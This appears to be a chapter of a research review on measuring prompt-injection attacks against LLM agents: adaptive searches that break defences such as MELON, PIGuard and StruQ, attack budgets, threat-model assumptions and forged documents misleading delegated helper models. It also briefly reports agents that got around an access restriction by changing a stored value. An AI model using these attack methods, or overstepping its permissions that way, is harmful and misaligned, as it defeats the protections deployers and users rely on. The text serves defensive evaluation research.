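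A cipher's key remains secret when its design leaks, but most defences against prompt injection have no equivalent. MELON, one of the few that rely on a secret, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a hidden instruction to summarise the tool results. If any tool call appears in both runs, the tool results probably caused it, so MELON raises an alarm.

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with an automated search, using an agent that ran on Llama-3.3-70B. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of MELON and in 95% with full knowledge. Knowing the design added 19 percentage points, but most of the search's success came from trying a text, observing the result and trying again.

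### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, attacked 12 defences in this way, including MELON. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Approach | Defence | Result for the adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
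| Extra text in the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training the model to resist | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training the model to resist | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checking with a secret | MELON | 95% |
| Checking with a secret | Data Sentinel | Got past it in every case |

Spotlighting adds delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. With AgentDojo's fixed texts, attack success rates against these two defenses were as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% for theirs. Measures similar to the first two looked fairly effective in the *IterInject* experiments, where the attacker had probably not prepared for them.

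All the automated attacks repeat the same loop of proposing texts, scoring the results, and keeping and revising the best. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts on each case. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people together beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors 100%. A challenge counted as beaten if any competitor beat it, so no single person had a 100% success rate.

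The percentages in the table aren't comparable with one another, because each defence faced the benchmark its developers had used or a similar one. In the tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers, the attacker was the user, while in most of the others it was an outsider. The attacker also had help that few real attackers would get, such as a filter's confidence score after each attempt. The results show that someone with enough information and patience can break these defences, but not how often an ordinary attacker would. They also don't cover designs like CaMeL, which restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise or resist hostile text.

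### Did access to the weights help?

Hofer and colleagues compared a white-box method with a black-box one on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. The white-box method, GCG, surrounds the attacker's instruction with 30 tokens and uses gradients to choose better ones over 800 steps. In the black-box method, TAP, one language model writes the whole text, another judges the agent's response, and the first then revises the most promising versions. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rates were:

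| What the attacker knows | GCG (white-box) | TAP (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's exact task | 23.0% | 44.6% |
| Only examples of typical tasks | 24.1% | 45.2% |

TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG, even though it needs less access. An attacker who has the weights can also run TAP, so the extra access isn't a handicap, but the result suggests that gradients are of little use for this kind of attack. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradients with random choices in two of the task areas, the success rate was about 33%, compared with about 25% for normal GCG.

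TAP depended heavily on GPT-5, the model that wrote its texts. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, the all-purpose texts' success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's 24.1%. A threat model therefore omits something important if it specifies the attacker's access to the target but not which model the attacker can use to write the texts.

Knowing the user's exact task made almost no difference to the average success rate. Against GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, TAP succeeded in 4.5% of trials with that knowledge and 4.7% without it. But the all-purpose texts never worked against GPT-5 on travel tasks, the one area that Hofer and colleagues had left out of the optimisation. This suggests that an attacker may not need to know the exact request, but does need a good idea of what the agent is for.

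Many attackers lack the target's weights but can download another model and optimise their attack on that. In one test, this helped only when both models came from the same family. Texts that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even these rates are higher than an attacker should expect, because the test used only cases where the attack had already worked on Qwen3-4B.

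### An attacker who can only count successes

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, give the attacker much less information than Nasr and colleagues do. Their attacker doesn't know which defence the agent has or what the user will ask. It plants one text $x$, which the agent may read while working on any of several requests $\mathbb{C}$, and learns only how often the text worked:

$$S(x) = \sum_{c \in \mathbb{C}} \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent carries out the attacker's task in case } c].$$

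This suits an attacker trying to redirect payments, who can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that fail. A language model uses the scores of earlier texts to predict what kind of defence is active, then writes a new version. By default it does this six times for each goal.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and several models on AgentDojo. The results below include GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, because it showed the largest change.

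| Agent's model | Defence | Benchmark's fixed text | After six rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | PIGuard | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Success fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash because Ma and colleagues required the final text to be new, even if an existing one worked better. A real attacker would keep the better text, so the higher figure is more realistic.

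More information didn't always help the attacker. In tests against the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues also told the rewriting model why each text had failed and how the filter had scored it. The success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, largely because the model focused on getting past the filter and wrote texts that no longer persuaded the agent. A better attacker would use the extra information better or ignore it. Success rose only from 26.0% after two rewrites to 30.8% after 12.

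In one study, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded against the PIGuard filter in 4.6% of cases. *AttriGuard* reports 52.5% for the same filter and model. Its attacker knew the user's request and the defence, saw how the defence reacted and had 200 attempts at each case. The two studies used different selections of AgentDojo cases, so the gap doesn't exactly measure how much knowledge and repeated attempts add, but it's too large to ignore when someone quotes a single success rate for PIGuard.

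### Two hundred tries

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p = 0.02$, the chance of at least one success is 18% after ten attempts, 64% after 50 and about 98% after 200. A defence that stops 98% of attempts is therefore much less safe than that figure suggests when an attacker can retry many times.

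Attempts often aren't independent, because they can fail for the same reason. The filter may recognise every version of the instruction, or the model may refuse the attacker's goal however the text presents it. Suppose attacks on one agent in 50 always work and attacks on the other 49 never do. A single attempt on a randomly chosen agent succeeds 2% of the time, and so do 200 attempts on the same agent. In general, if each target has its own fixed probability that an attempt succeeds, the formula with the average $p$ gives an upper bound on the overall success rate. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that bound, because $p$ then rises from one attempt to the next.

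The adaptive tests in *AttriGuard* can be used to check this. The AttriGuard defence repeats each of the agent's steps with a version of the outside content that is less able to instruct the agent, and blocks tool calls that no longer appear in the repeat. *AttriGuard* reports attacks on this defence and three others on 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, first with 200 attempts per case and then with 500. The middle column shows what the 200-attempt results would imply if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

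| Defence | Success within 200 attempts | Expected within 500 if independent | Measured within 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 82.0% | 98.6% | 90.2% |
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 84.4% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 58.3% | 31.1% |
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 15.6% | 6.6% |

The extra 300 attempts achieved far less than they would have if attempts were independent, even though the attacker was learning throughout. Half of the successful attacks on PIGuard needed no more than about five attempts. So some cases were easy, and many of the rest were nearly impossible for this search. A different kind of attack might still succeed on those, and a defence's developers aren't always the most likely to find it.

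Hofer and colleagues' results for GPT-5 show the same pattern. Each of four optimisation runs produced an all-purpose text, which the researchers tried six times on each combination. The texts succeeded in 4.7% of trials but worked at least once on 30% of the combinations. The 30% must count more than one trial per run, because four trials at 4.7% could reach at most 18.8%. If it counts all 24 trials, independent trials would have given about 69%. Neither the 4.7% nor the 30% includes the attempts made while the texts were being optimised.

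### Success as a function of budget

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports success rates for every budget up to several hundred attempts. Its measure, ASR@$k$, is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first $k$ attempts succeeded. One version of the attack starts with AgentDojo's standard text and has a language model rewrite it after each failure.

Against Qwen3.6-35B, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 10.4% with one attempt to 68.2% with 601, over almost 950 scenarios. Claude Haiku 5.5 was more resistant, and the same increase in attempts raised the rate only from 4.1% to 6.2%, or from four to six of 97 scenarios. If every attempt on Haiku had had an independent 4.1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have broken 98.5% of the scenarios.

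Damianakis and Psounis also ran two attackers whose developers had prepared them in advance. Climbing the Hill (CtH) learned to write injections through reinforcement learning against other models. PIMiner built up a library of strategies by practising on Qwen3.6-35B itself, with scenarios from the same benchmark. The budgets in the table are roughly equal in computing cost, with the preparation included:

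| Attacker | Success on the first attempt | Attempts allowed | Success within that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 42.6% | 41 | 84.1% |
| PIMiner | 31.9% | 32 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, rewriting a known text | 10.4% | 601 | 68.2% |

Each PIMiner attempt used about 24 times as much computing as an AutoPI attempt, so a comparison at 32 attempts each would have favoured PIMiner. But an attacker may also be limited in how many attempts they get. The first column is the most relevant to an attacker who can rehearse elsewhere but gets only one chance at the real system, and there preparation made success three to four times as likely.

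### When the attacker gets one try

Experiments rarely charge the attacker for failing. As Damianakis and Psounis note, each failed attempt on a real system is a chance to get caught. Suppose every failure has a probability $d$ of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. With unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p + d - pd}.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $d = 0.05$, this comes to 29%. A 5% risk of discovery per failure therefore removes most of the advantage an attacker would otherwise get from 200 attempts.

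The task can also limit the number of attempts. Someone who intercepts the analyst's plan in the programming team may get only one chance per project, and *Evo-Attacker* allows at most three altered tool results per task. *AttriGuard* describes a "realistic" attacker who doesn't know the system, the defence or the user's request and can't see what the agent does. This attacker can't revise a failed text because they can't see that it failed.

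An outsider can still get many attempts by planting one text where many agents will read it. If agents from 200 companies open the same web page, the attacker gets 200 attempts. But the attack will probably succeed against either all or none of the companies that run the same model behind the same filter, so the number of different set-ups matters more than the number of visits.

### Help that the threat model leaves out

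A benchmark's builder knows the user's request, the correct answer and how the program decides whether an attack succeeded. If any of this reaches the model that writes the attacks, the attacker has information an outsider would lack, even if the paper describes the setting as black-box.

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates what the benchmark's builders know from what the attacker knows. Its benchmark tests attacks whose goals closely resemble the correct result. For example, if a user wants to schedule a recurring payment of 50, the attacker tries to make it 51. The builders have access to the full task descriptions, reference solutions and scoring interfaces. The model that writes the attacks gets the user's request, the content the agent will read, one acceptable answer and the criteria for a valid attack goal. For agent tasks, it also gets descriptions of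 the tools and relevant facts about the starting situation.

That is still far more than the author of a web page would normally know. The attacks used three attempts per case and were not adapted to the model. Those that aimed for a slightly wrong answer succeeded more often than those with unrelated goals on all seven models. On language tasks such as question answering, the difference ranged from 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it to resist injections, the success rate was 3.2% for unrelated goals and 36.7% for slightly wrong answers.

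Gong and colleagues conclude that resisting one set of goals doesn't imply resisting others. Their results support this but don't show how much of the increase comes from the goals themselves. The attacks with unrelated goals came from existing collections, while the others came from a model that had read the task and an acceptable answer. Giving that model the same information and asking it to pursue the unrelated goals would help separate the effect of the goals from the effect of how the attacks were written.

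Other studies also give the attacker this kind of help, but the threat model doesn't always mention it. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the agent, but the prompt for their rewriting model includes the tool calls that the attacker wants and the test for success. Damianakis and Psounis openly give their attacker the user's current task and call the setting "deliberately permissive". Readers often have to check the prompt that produced the attacks, as well as the threat model, to find out what the attacker knew.

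### How long do secrets last?

An attacker who starts without this knowledge may be able to extract it. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents MASLeak, an attack that sends queries to a multi-agent system to make it reveal its configuration. The attack usually averaged fewer than ten queries. The details it extracted about the agents' tools were more than 93% accurate, but that figure excludes failed extractions, and some of the tested systems ran on GPT-4o, so it doesn't indicate how often the attack would work today.

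An attacker without inside access can also learn about a system's topology, meaning which agents write to which. The attacker in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) words queries so that the final answer exposes some of what the agents wrote along the way, then tries to reconstruct the topology from it. The attacker can then look for agents that receive many messages or connect many others.

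*WebWeaver* (2026) describes a way to do this without asking the agents to identify themselves, a request that a keyword filter could easily block. The attacker first collects conversations from its own multi-agent systems, whose topologies it knows, and trains a model to infer connections from what the agents discuss. It then uses the model to estimate the target's topology from the target's conversations.

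*Phantom Structure Injection* and *Illusion* are both defences against such attacks. *Illusion* disguises the topology while trying to preserve the system's behaviour. Kerckhoffs's principle applies to these defences as well, so in a fair test the attacker would know that the topology is disguised and how, and the test would measure how much the attacker can still recover.

Until a system has passed such a test, its owner should assume that any customer can learn how it works. An attacker who controls only a web page can't send the system queries, but can gain that access by signing up if the service is open to the public.

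## How should results under different threat models be compared?

Assuming that the attacker knows how a system works makes a security test harder to pass. Passing is therefore stronger evidence that the system is secure, but failing is weaker evidence that it is vulnerable in practice, because many real attackers would know less.

The general rule applies whenever one attacker can do everything another can and more besides. The stronger attacker can always ignore the extra powers and copy the weaker one. If $W$ is the set of attacks open to the weaker attacker and $S$ the larger set open to the stronger one, then

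$$\max_{a \in W} P(\text{success} \mid a) \ \le\ \max_{a \in S} P(\text{success} \mid a).$$

This gives four cases:

| | Attacker with little access | Attacker with much access |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | Strong evidence of weakness, because anyone with more access can do the same | Weak evidence about ordinary attackers, who may lack that access |
| The attack fails | Weak evidence of safety, because more access might be enough | Strong evidence of safety, if the attack was a good one |

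The condition in the last cell matters because experiments measure the success rate of the best attack the researchers found, not the maximum possible rate. Apart from sampling error, a measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what that kind of attacker could achieve. A low rate may mean that the defence is good or that the attack was poor.

Giving an attacker extra powers can lower the measured success rate if researchers use those powers badly. For example, Hofer and colleagues' white-box attack did worse than their black-box one. In a fair test of a stronger attacker, researchers also try the weaker attacker's methods and report whichever worked best.

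A stronger attacker can also appear harmless when a system fails without any attacker. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave pairs of agents tasks that involved private data, then checked whether the agents shared data that the task didn't require. Private data leaked into the messages between agents in 69.3% of runs with no attacker, 70.6% with a weak attacker who planted content, and 66.3% with a strong one who controlled tools or agent roles. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the rates are out of date.

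The breakdown by El Yagoubi and colleagues shows that attacks made almost no difference to the rate. They still attribute the high overall rate to the attacks, because they had found rates of only 28% to 35% in separate tests without an attacker. A reader who saw the 66.3% without the 69.3% for comparison could easily attribute it to the strong attacker.

Many pairs of attackers can't be ranked, because each has powers the other lacks. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares two studies that seem to disagree about topology. In He and colleagues' experiments, chains of agents were especially vulnerable to an attacker who rewrote messages. In MAMA, a benchmark where a dishonest agent tries to extract personal data from another agent, chains were among the topologies that leaked least. Baek and colleagues see no contradiction, since the attackers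 control different things and have different goals. A chain's small number of links probably explains both its vulnerability to rewriting and its low leakage, since personal data has few routes to the dishonest agent.

### From one step to the whole attack

A success rate may also cover only part of an attack. Take an invented example in which researchers put hostile text directly into an agent's context, and the agent adopts the instruction in 60% of trials. In the deployed system, the attacker can only add a document to a collection, and a second agent has to carry out the instruction. The whole attack then has four steps:

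| Step | Probability | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| The system retrieves the document | $P(\text{retrieved})$ | 0.3 |
| The first agent adopts the instruction | $P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved})$ | 0.6 |
| The first agent passes it on | $P(\text{passed on} \mid \text{adopted})$ | 0.5 |
| The second agent acts on it | $P(\text{acted} \mid \text{passed on})$ | 0.8 |

The chance that the attack works from start to finish is

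$$0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.072,$$

or about 7%. The 60% and the 7% can both be correct for the same system and the same text.

Each value has to come from trials in which the earlier steps succeeded. The 0.8, for instance, should measure how the second agent responds to the first agent's wording, which may differ from the attacker's. Combining values from four papers would rarely give a valid result, because the papers probably used different models and texts. The same text also has to work at all four steps, and a text written to rank highly in a search may be less persuasive to an agent that reads it.

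Even if the other three values are unknown, 60% is an upper limit on this text's overall success rate, because the text cannot succeed from start to finish more often than it succeeds at any one step. The true rate depends on the attacker. If the attacker could raise the chance of retrieval to 0.98, as Chang and colleagues did in one of their tests, the overall rate would be about 24%.

### What an attack success rate counts

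Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen calculate their own attack success rate, but they count different events over different sets of cases. The choice of unit alone can change the rate severalfold. If an attack takes over one of five agents in 60 of 100 runs and none in the rest, its success rate is 60% per run but 12% per agent.

The events counted as successes also differ in seriousness. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of success: the model's reply changes, the agent's goal or choice of action changes, or the attack causes a verifiable change outside the agent. When the analyst in the programming team reads a hostile web page, it might repeat the false set-up step in its plan, which is a changed reply. The tester might then decide to run the resulting code, which is a changed action. The attack reaches the outside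 world only if the attacker's program runs, and even then a sealed test environment might prevent any damage. The shifted biology answers reported by He and colleagues involve no outside action, so their success rates can't be compared with the rate at which Triedman and colleagues got systems to try to run a program.

Papers often omit the details needed for a comparison. Of the 44 works, 38 report the topology and 32 give information about the models, but only 18 state the exact number of agents. Without that number, a reader can't work out what share of the agents an attacker controls.

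Twenty of the works examine full records of what the agents did, but only one builds an explicit graph of which events depended on which. A record may show that one agent read hostile text and another later ran a program, without showing that the first event caused the second. Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run with one step changed or removed to see whether the outcome changes.

The audit also shows that researchers have done little testing of systems that agents can join or leave. Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 works. The other two let existing agents start a limited number of new ones, all under one administrator. The literature therefore offers little evidence about whether an attacker could get an agent admitted to a system, or whether the owner could remove it afterwards.

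### Did the interaction cause the failure?

An attack on a multi-agent system may cause a failure that would happen just the same with one agent, which Yang and colleagues call an inherited failure. Interaction between agents can also make a failure more likely or more damaging. It can create a new failure too, as when an agent combines two harmless-looking fragments into an instruction. Some failures, such as a rigged vote, can occur only in a group.

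Suppose the programming team runs an attacker's program in 30% of trials, and a single agent with the same model, browser and permission to run code also does so in 30% of trials. The failure would then be inherited, because dividing the work among three agents would have made no difference. Reorganising the team would probably not help.

The audit found 21 works that study failures with a single-agent counterpart, but only six of them compare the multi-agent system with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works on a multi-agent system, but not that it works better there than on a single agent. When a failure has no single-agent counterpart, researchers can keep the agents and change the relation between them, for example by removing a link. Of the 36 works that study such failures, 12 do something similar. Some works study both kinds of failure, so the two groups overlap.

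*AgentLeak* is one of the six. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each task with a single agent and again with two agents on the same model, which gave 4,979 valid comparisons. Private data appeared in the final answer in 43.2% of the single-agent runs and 27.2% of the two-agent runs. When they also counted private data in shared memory and in messages between the agents, the two-agent figure rose to 68.9%.

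Whether the second agent made the system less safe therefore depends on what an observer can see. An outsider who sees only the final answer learns less from the pair than from a single agent. Someone who can read the internal messages learns much more, but a single agent has no such messages, so the 68.9% figure has no true single-agent equivalent. That figure also counts unnecessary sharing between two agents of the same system as a leak, whether or not anyone unauthorised could read it.

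The choice of single agent matters too. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 180 questions about invented facts. The answers were in a store of files, to which the researchers added forgeries while leaving the genuine record in place. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 delegated the search to the weaker Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol delegated it to the weaker GPT-5.6-terra. The table shows how often each arrangement gave the forged answer:

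| Product and forgery | Stronger model alone | Weaker model alone | Stronger delegates to weaker | Stronger delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false archivist's note | 0.6% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 0.6% | 75.6% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Codex, false archivist's note | 0% | 32.2% | 24.4% | 0.6% |

Delegating a search of a store without forgeries never produced the wrong answer, so delegation alone wasn't the cause. Delegating to an equally strong model was also safe. These controls support Wang and Mannby's conclusion that the weaker reader causes the failure.

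They also say the failure appears only in a multi-agent system, but this is true only in comparison with the stronger model. The weaker model failed on its own in every row, and with five forged documents it failed almost twice as often as the two models together. A company that adds a cheap helper to a strong agent should compare the pair with the strong agent alone. If the company would otherwise use the cheap model for everything, the pair is safer.

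The strong models' near-perfect results also depend on the type of forgery. Wang and Mannby report two errors in 1,080 trials without delegation, but that total leaves out forgeries that misled the strong models even without delegation. One of these, a simple notice claiming to correct the record, fooled Opus 5 on 31 of the 180 questions and GPT-5.6-sol on 172. Delegation makes a large difference only when the stronger model would notice the forgery and the weaker one would not.

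A separate simulation changed the relation between the agents instead. A worker agent reported its conclusion to one of five other models, which gave the final answer without seeing the source. When an attacker misled the worker, the final answer was wrong in 94.7% to 98.0% of trials, depending on the model. When the final models were also given the source, they made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were still misled. The earlier errors therefore came from the final models not seeing the evidence, rather than from an inability to judge it.

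### How strong should the assumed attacker be?

Some researchers assume that a model always obeys hostile text instead of estimating how often it does. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies services whose customers share one database, such as a booking system for many hotels. In the usual design, the agent names the hotel whose records it wants, and the server checks that the user may see them. A manager who runs ten hotels passes this check for all ten. A hostile email about one hotel could therefore make the manager's agent fetch records from the other nine.

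Baig and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and what it asks for. In their design, the agent's requests don't name a hotel, and the server uses the user's verified login to determine which records it may return. If the design works, it works for any current or future model.

They argue that testing can't provide the same assurance, because passing any number of trials doesn't rule out failure. A model that passes 1,000 independent trials in a row could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar requests would have about 3,000 failures.

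Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that the program around a model should, like an operating system, protect itself even when someone tricks its user into doing something foolish. They tried 16 attacks on four personal-assistant agents. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, the most popular of the four. On IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, 7 of the 12 applicable attacks worked.

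Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three trials. This suits their question, because one success proves that the program doesn't prevent the attack. But results counted under this rule don't show how often the attack works on a single try.

An experiment by Baig and colleagues shows how much the assumption of full control can change a result. Agents given a plausible pretext made out-of-scope requests in 26 of 41 trials, and with the usual design, the server granted all 26. The success rate is therefore 100% for an attacker who fully controls the agent and 63% for one who relies on the pretext.

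Even this attacker can't forge digital signatures, obtain the database password or run code on the server. When Baig and colleagues removed the hotel's name from the requests, agents in 12 of 56 trials got around the restriction by changing a stored value that determined whose data they could read. The design is safe only if agents can't alter that value. The formal goal allows an agent to return anything its user is entitled to see, so meeting it doesn't prevent the manager's agent from mixing up the ten hotels.

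Critics of threat models that assume very strong attackers ask what real attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues raised this question about machine-learning research in 2018, and Apruzzese and colleagues returned to it in 2022. A defense can make agents less useful even if the attack it guards against never happens. In Xu, Liu and Nakayama's tests on mostly small models, for example, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but more than halved the number of tasks the agents completed. An attack success rate measured against an all-powerful attacker also doesn't help an agent's owner decide which of several weaknesses to fix first.

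The evidence about real attackers is patchy, and no source includes attacks that nobody noticed. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in which the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious "skills", add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. It is therefore realistic to assume an attacker who publishes a harmful add-on. Research papers are a poor guide to how common other attacks are. Chu notes that the search behind the survey of 116 papers systematically left out hacker conference talks, vendors' security advisories and red-team reports, where evidence of real attacks often appears.

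The disagreement narrows when each component has its own assumption about whether an attacker controls it. Strangers' text reaches a model in ordinary use, with almost no effort from the attacker, and even models from 2026 sometimes follow instructions in it, so assuming that an attacker controls the model's output exaggerates the threat only moderately. Controlling the message router requires a break-in, so an owner needs some reason to expect one before giving up much usefulness to prevent it. Baig et al. and Pirch et al. both follow this pattern, with an attacker who is unlimited inside the model and limited outside it.

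Realistic success rates are still needed for failures that restricting access cannot prevent, such as an agent giving the wrong answer to a question it is allowed to answer.

### What a defence leaves out

A defence's success rate applies only to the attacks in its threat model. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that learns from past runs what an agent normally does. Before each action, a classifier examines the sequence of actions so far and the source of each value the agent wants to use. The defence checks doubtful cases against a list of known values from trusted sources, and then a language model compares the action with the user's request.

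On AgentDojo and a related benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. The 94.3% counts only injections that would have worked without the defence. If those were 20% of all injections, about 1.1% of all injections would still work with it.

The threat model leaves out several kinds of attack:

- An injection may change only what the agent writes, such as a false summary or a link to a fraudulent website.
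- Someone may alter a document on its way to the agent.
- A user may try to manipulate the model directly.
- A request may be ambiguous, such as "pay the bill" when there are several bills.

It also assumes that the system prompt, the underlying model and the code of the tools are trustworthy at the start.

These exclusions make sense for a defence that works by blocking actions, and Sequeira and colleagues state them clearly. But they leave out much of what can go wrong between agents. If Agent-Sentry protected only the analyst in the programming team, a false set-up step could still get out through the analyst's plan, because the plan is text and not an action. If it protected the tester, it would have an action to check, but someone would first have to decide whether a message from the programmer counts as a trusted source, which a threat model for one agent doesn't settle. The exclusions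 also leave out attackers who rewrite messages between agents, and forgeries that change only an answer, like those in Wang and Mannby's experiment.

The exclusions also affect how much protection an owner gets overall. Suppose half of the attacks that would succeed without the defence change only text, which the defence doesn't cover. If it blocks 94.3% of the other half, it stops about 47% of the total. Attackers who know about the defence would probably shift towards the attacks it doesn't cover, which would lower the figure further.

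### What a paper should report

Baek and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and whether the attacker adapted to the defence. Yang and colleagues add what unit the success rate counts and how success was checked. The table combines these points with the others needed for a comparison, and applies them to the 41.7% that Wang and Mannby measured for Claude Code with five forged documents.

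| What to report | The Claude Code result |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | The forged answer to a question with two options, which the system answers correctly when there is no forgery |
| Number of trials | 180 questions, with one run each |
| Write access | The attacker can add files but leaves the genuine record in place |
| Knowledge and adaptation | The researchers fixed the forgeries' telltale flaws in advance and did not tune them to a model |
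| Steps taken for granted | The stronger model has to delegate the search, but the weaker model has to find the files itself |
| Agents and models | Claude Opus 5 delegates to Haiku 4.5 through Claude Code's own mechanism |
| Comparisons | Each model alone, an equally strong helper, and a store without forgeries |
| Uncertainty | About seven percentage points either way; across the whole study, repeated runs of a question disagreed 13.0% of the time |
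| Consequence | A wrong answer, with no harmful action |

The row on steps taken for granted shows the main gap. Wang and Mannby removed Opus 5's file tools to force it to delegate, so the 41.7% doesn't account for how often Claude Code would delegate on its own. If Claude Code delegated half of such searches and Opus 5 handled the rest alone, the overall rate would be about 21%.

The attacker would also need to choose the right forgery. Repeating a false claim in several documents worked well in the researchers' own test program but never in Codex, where the forged archivist's note worked. The attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search.
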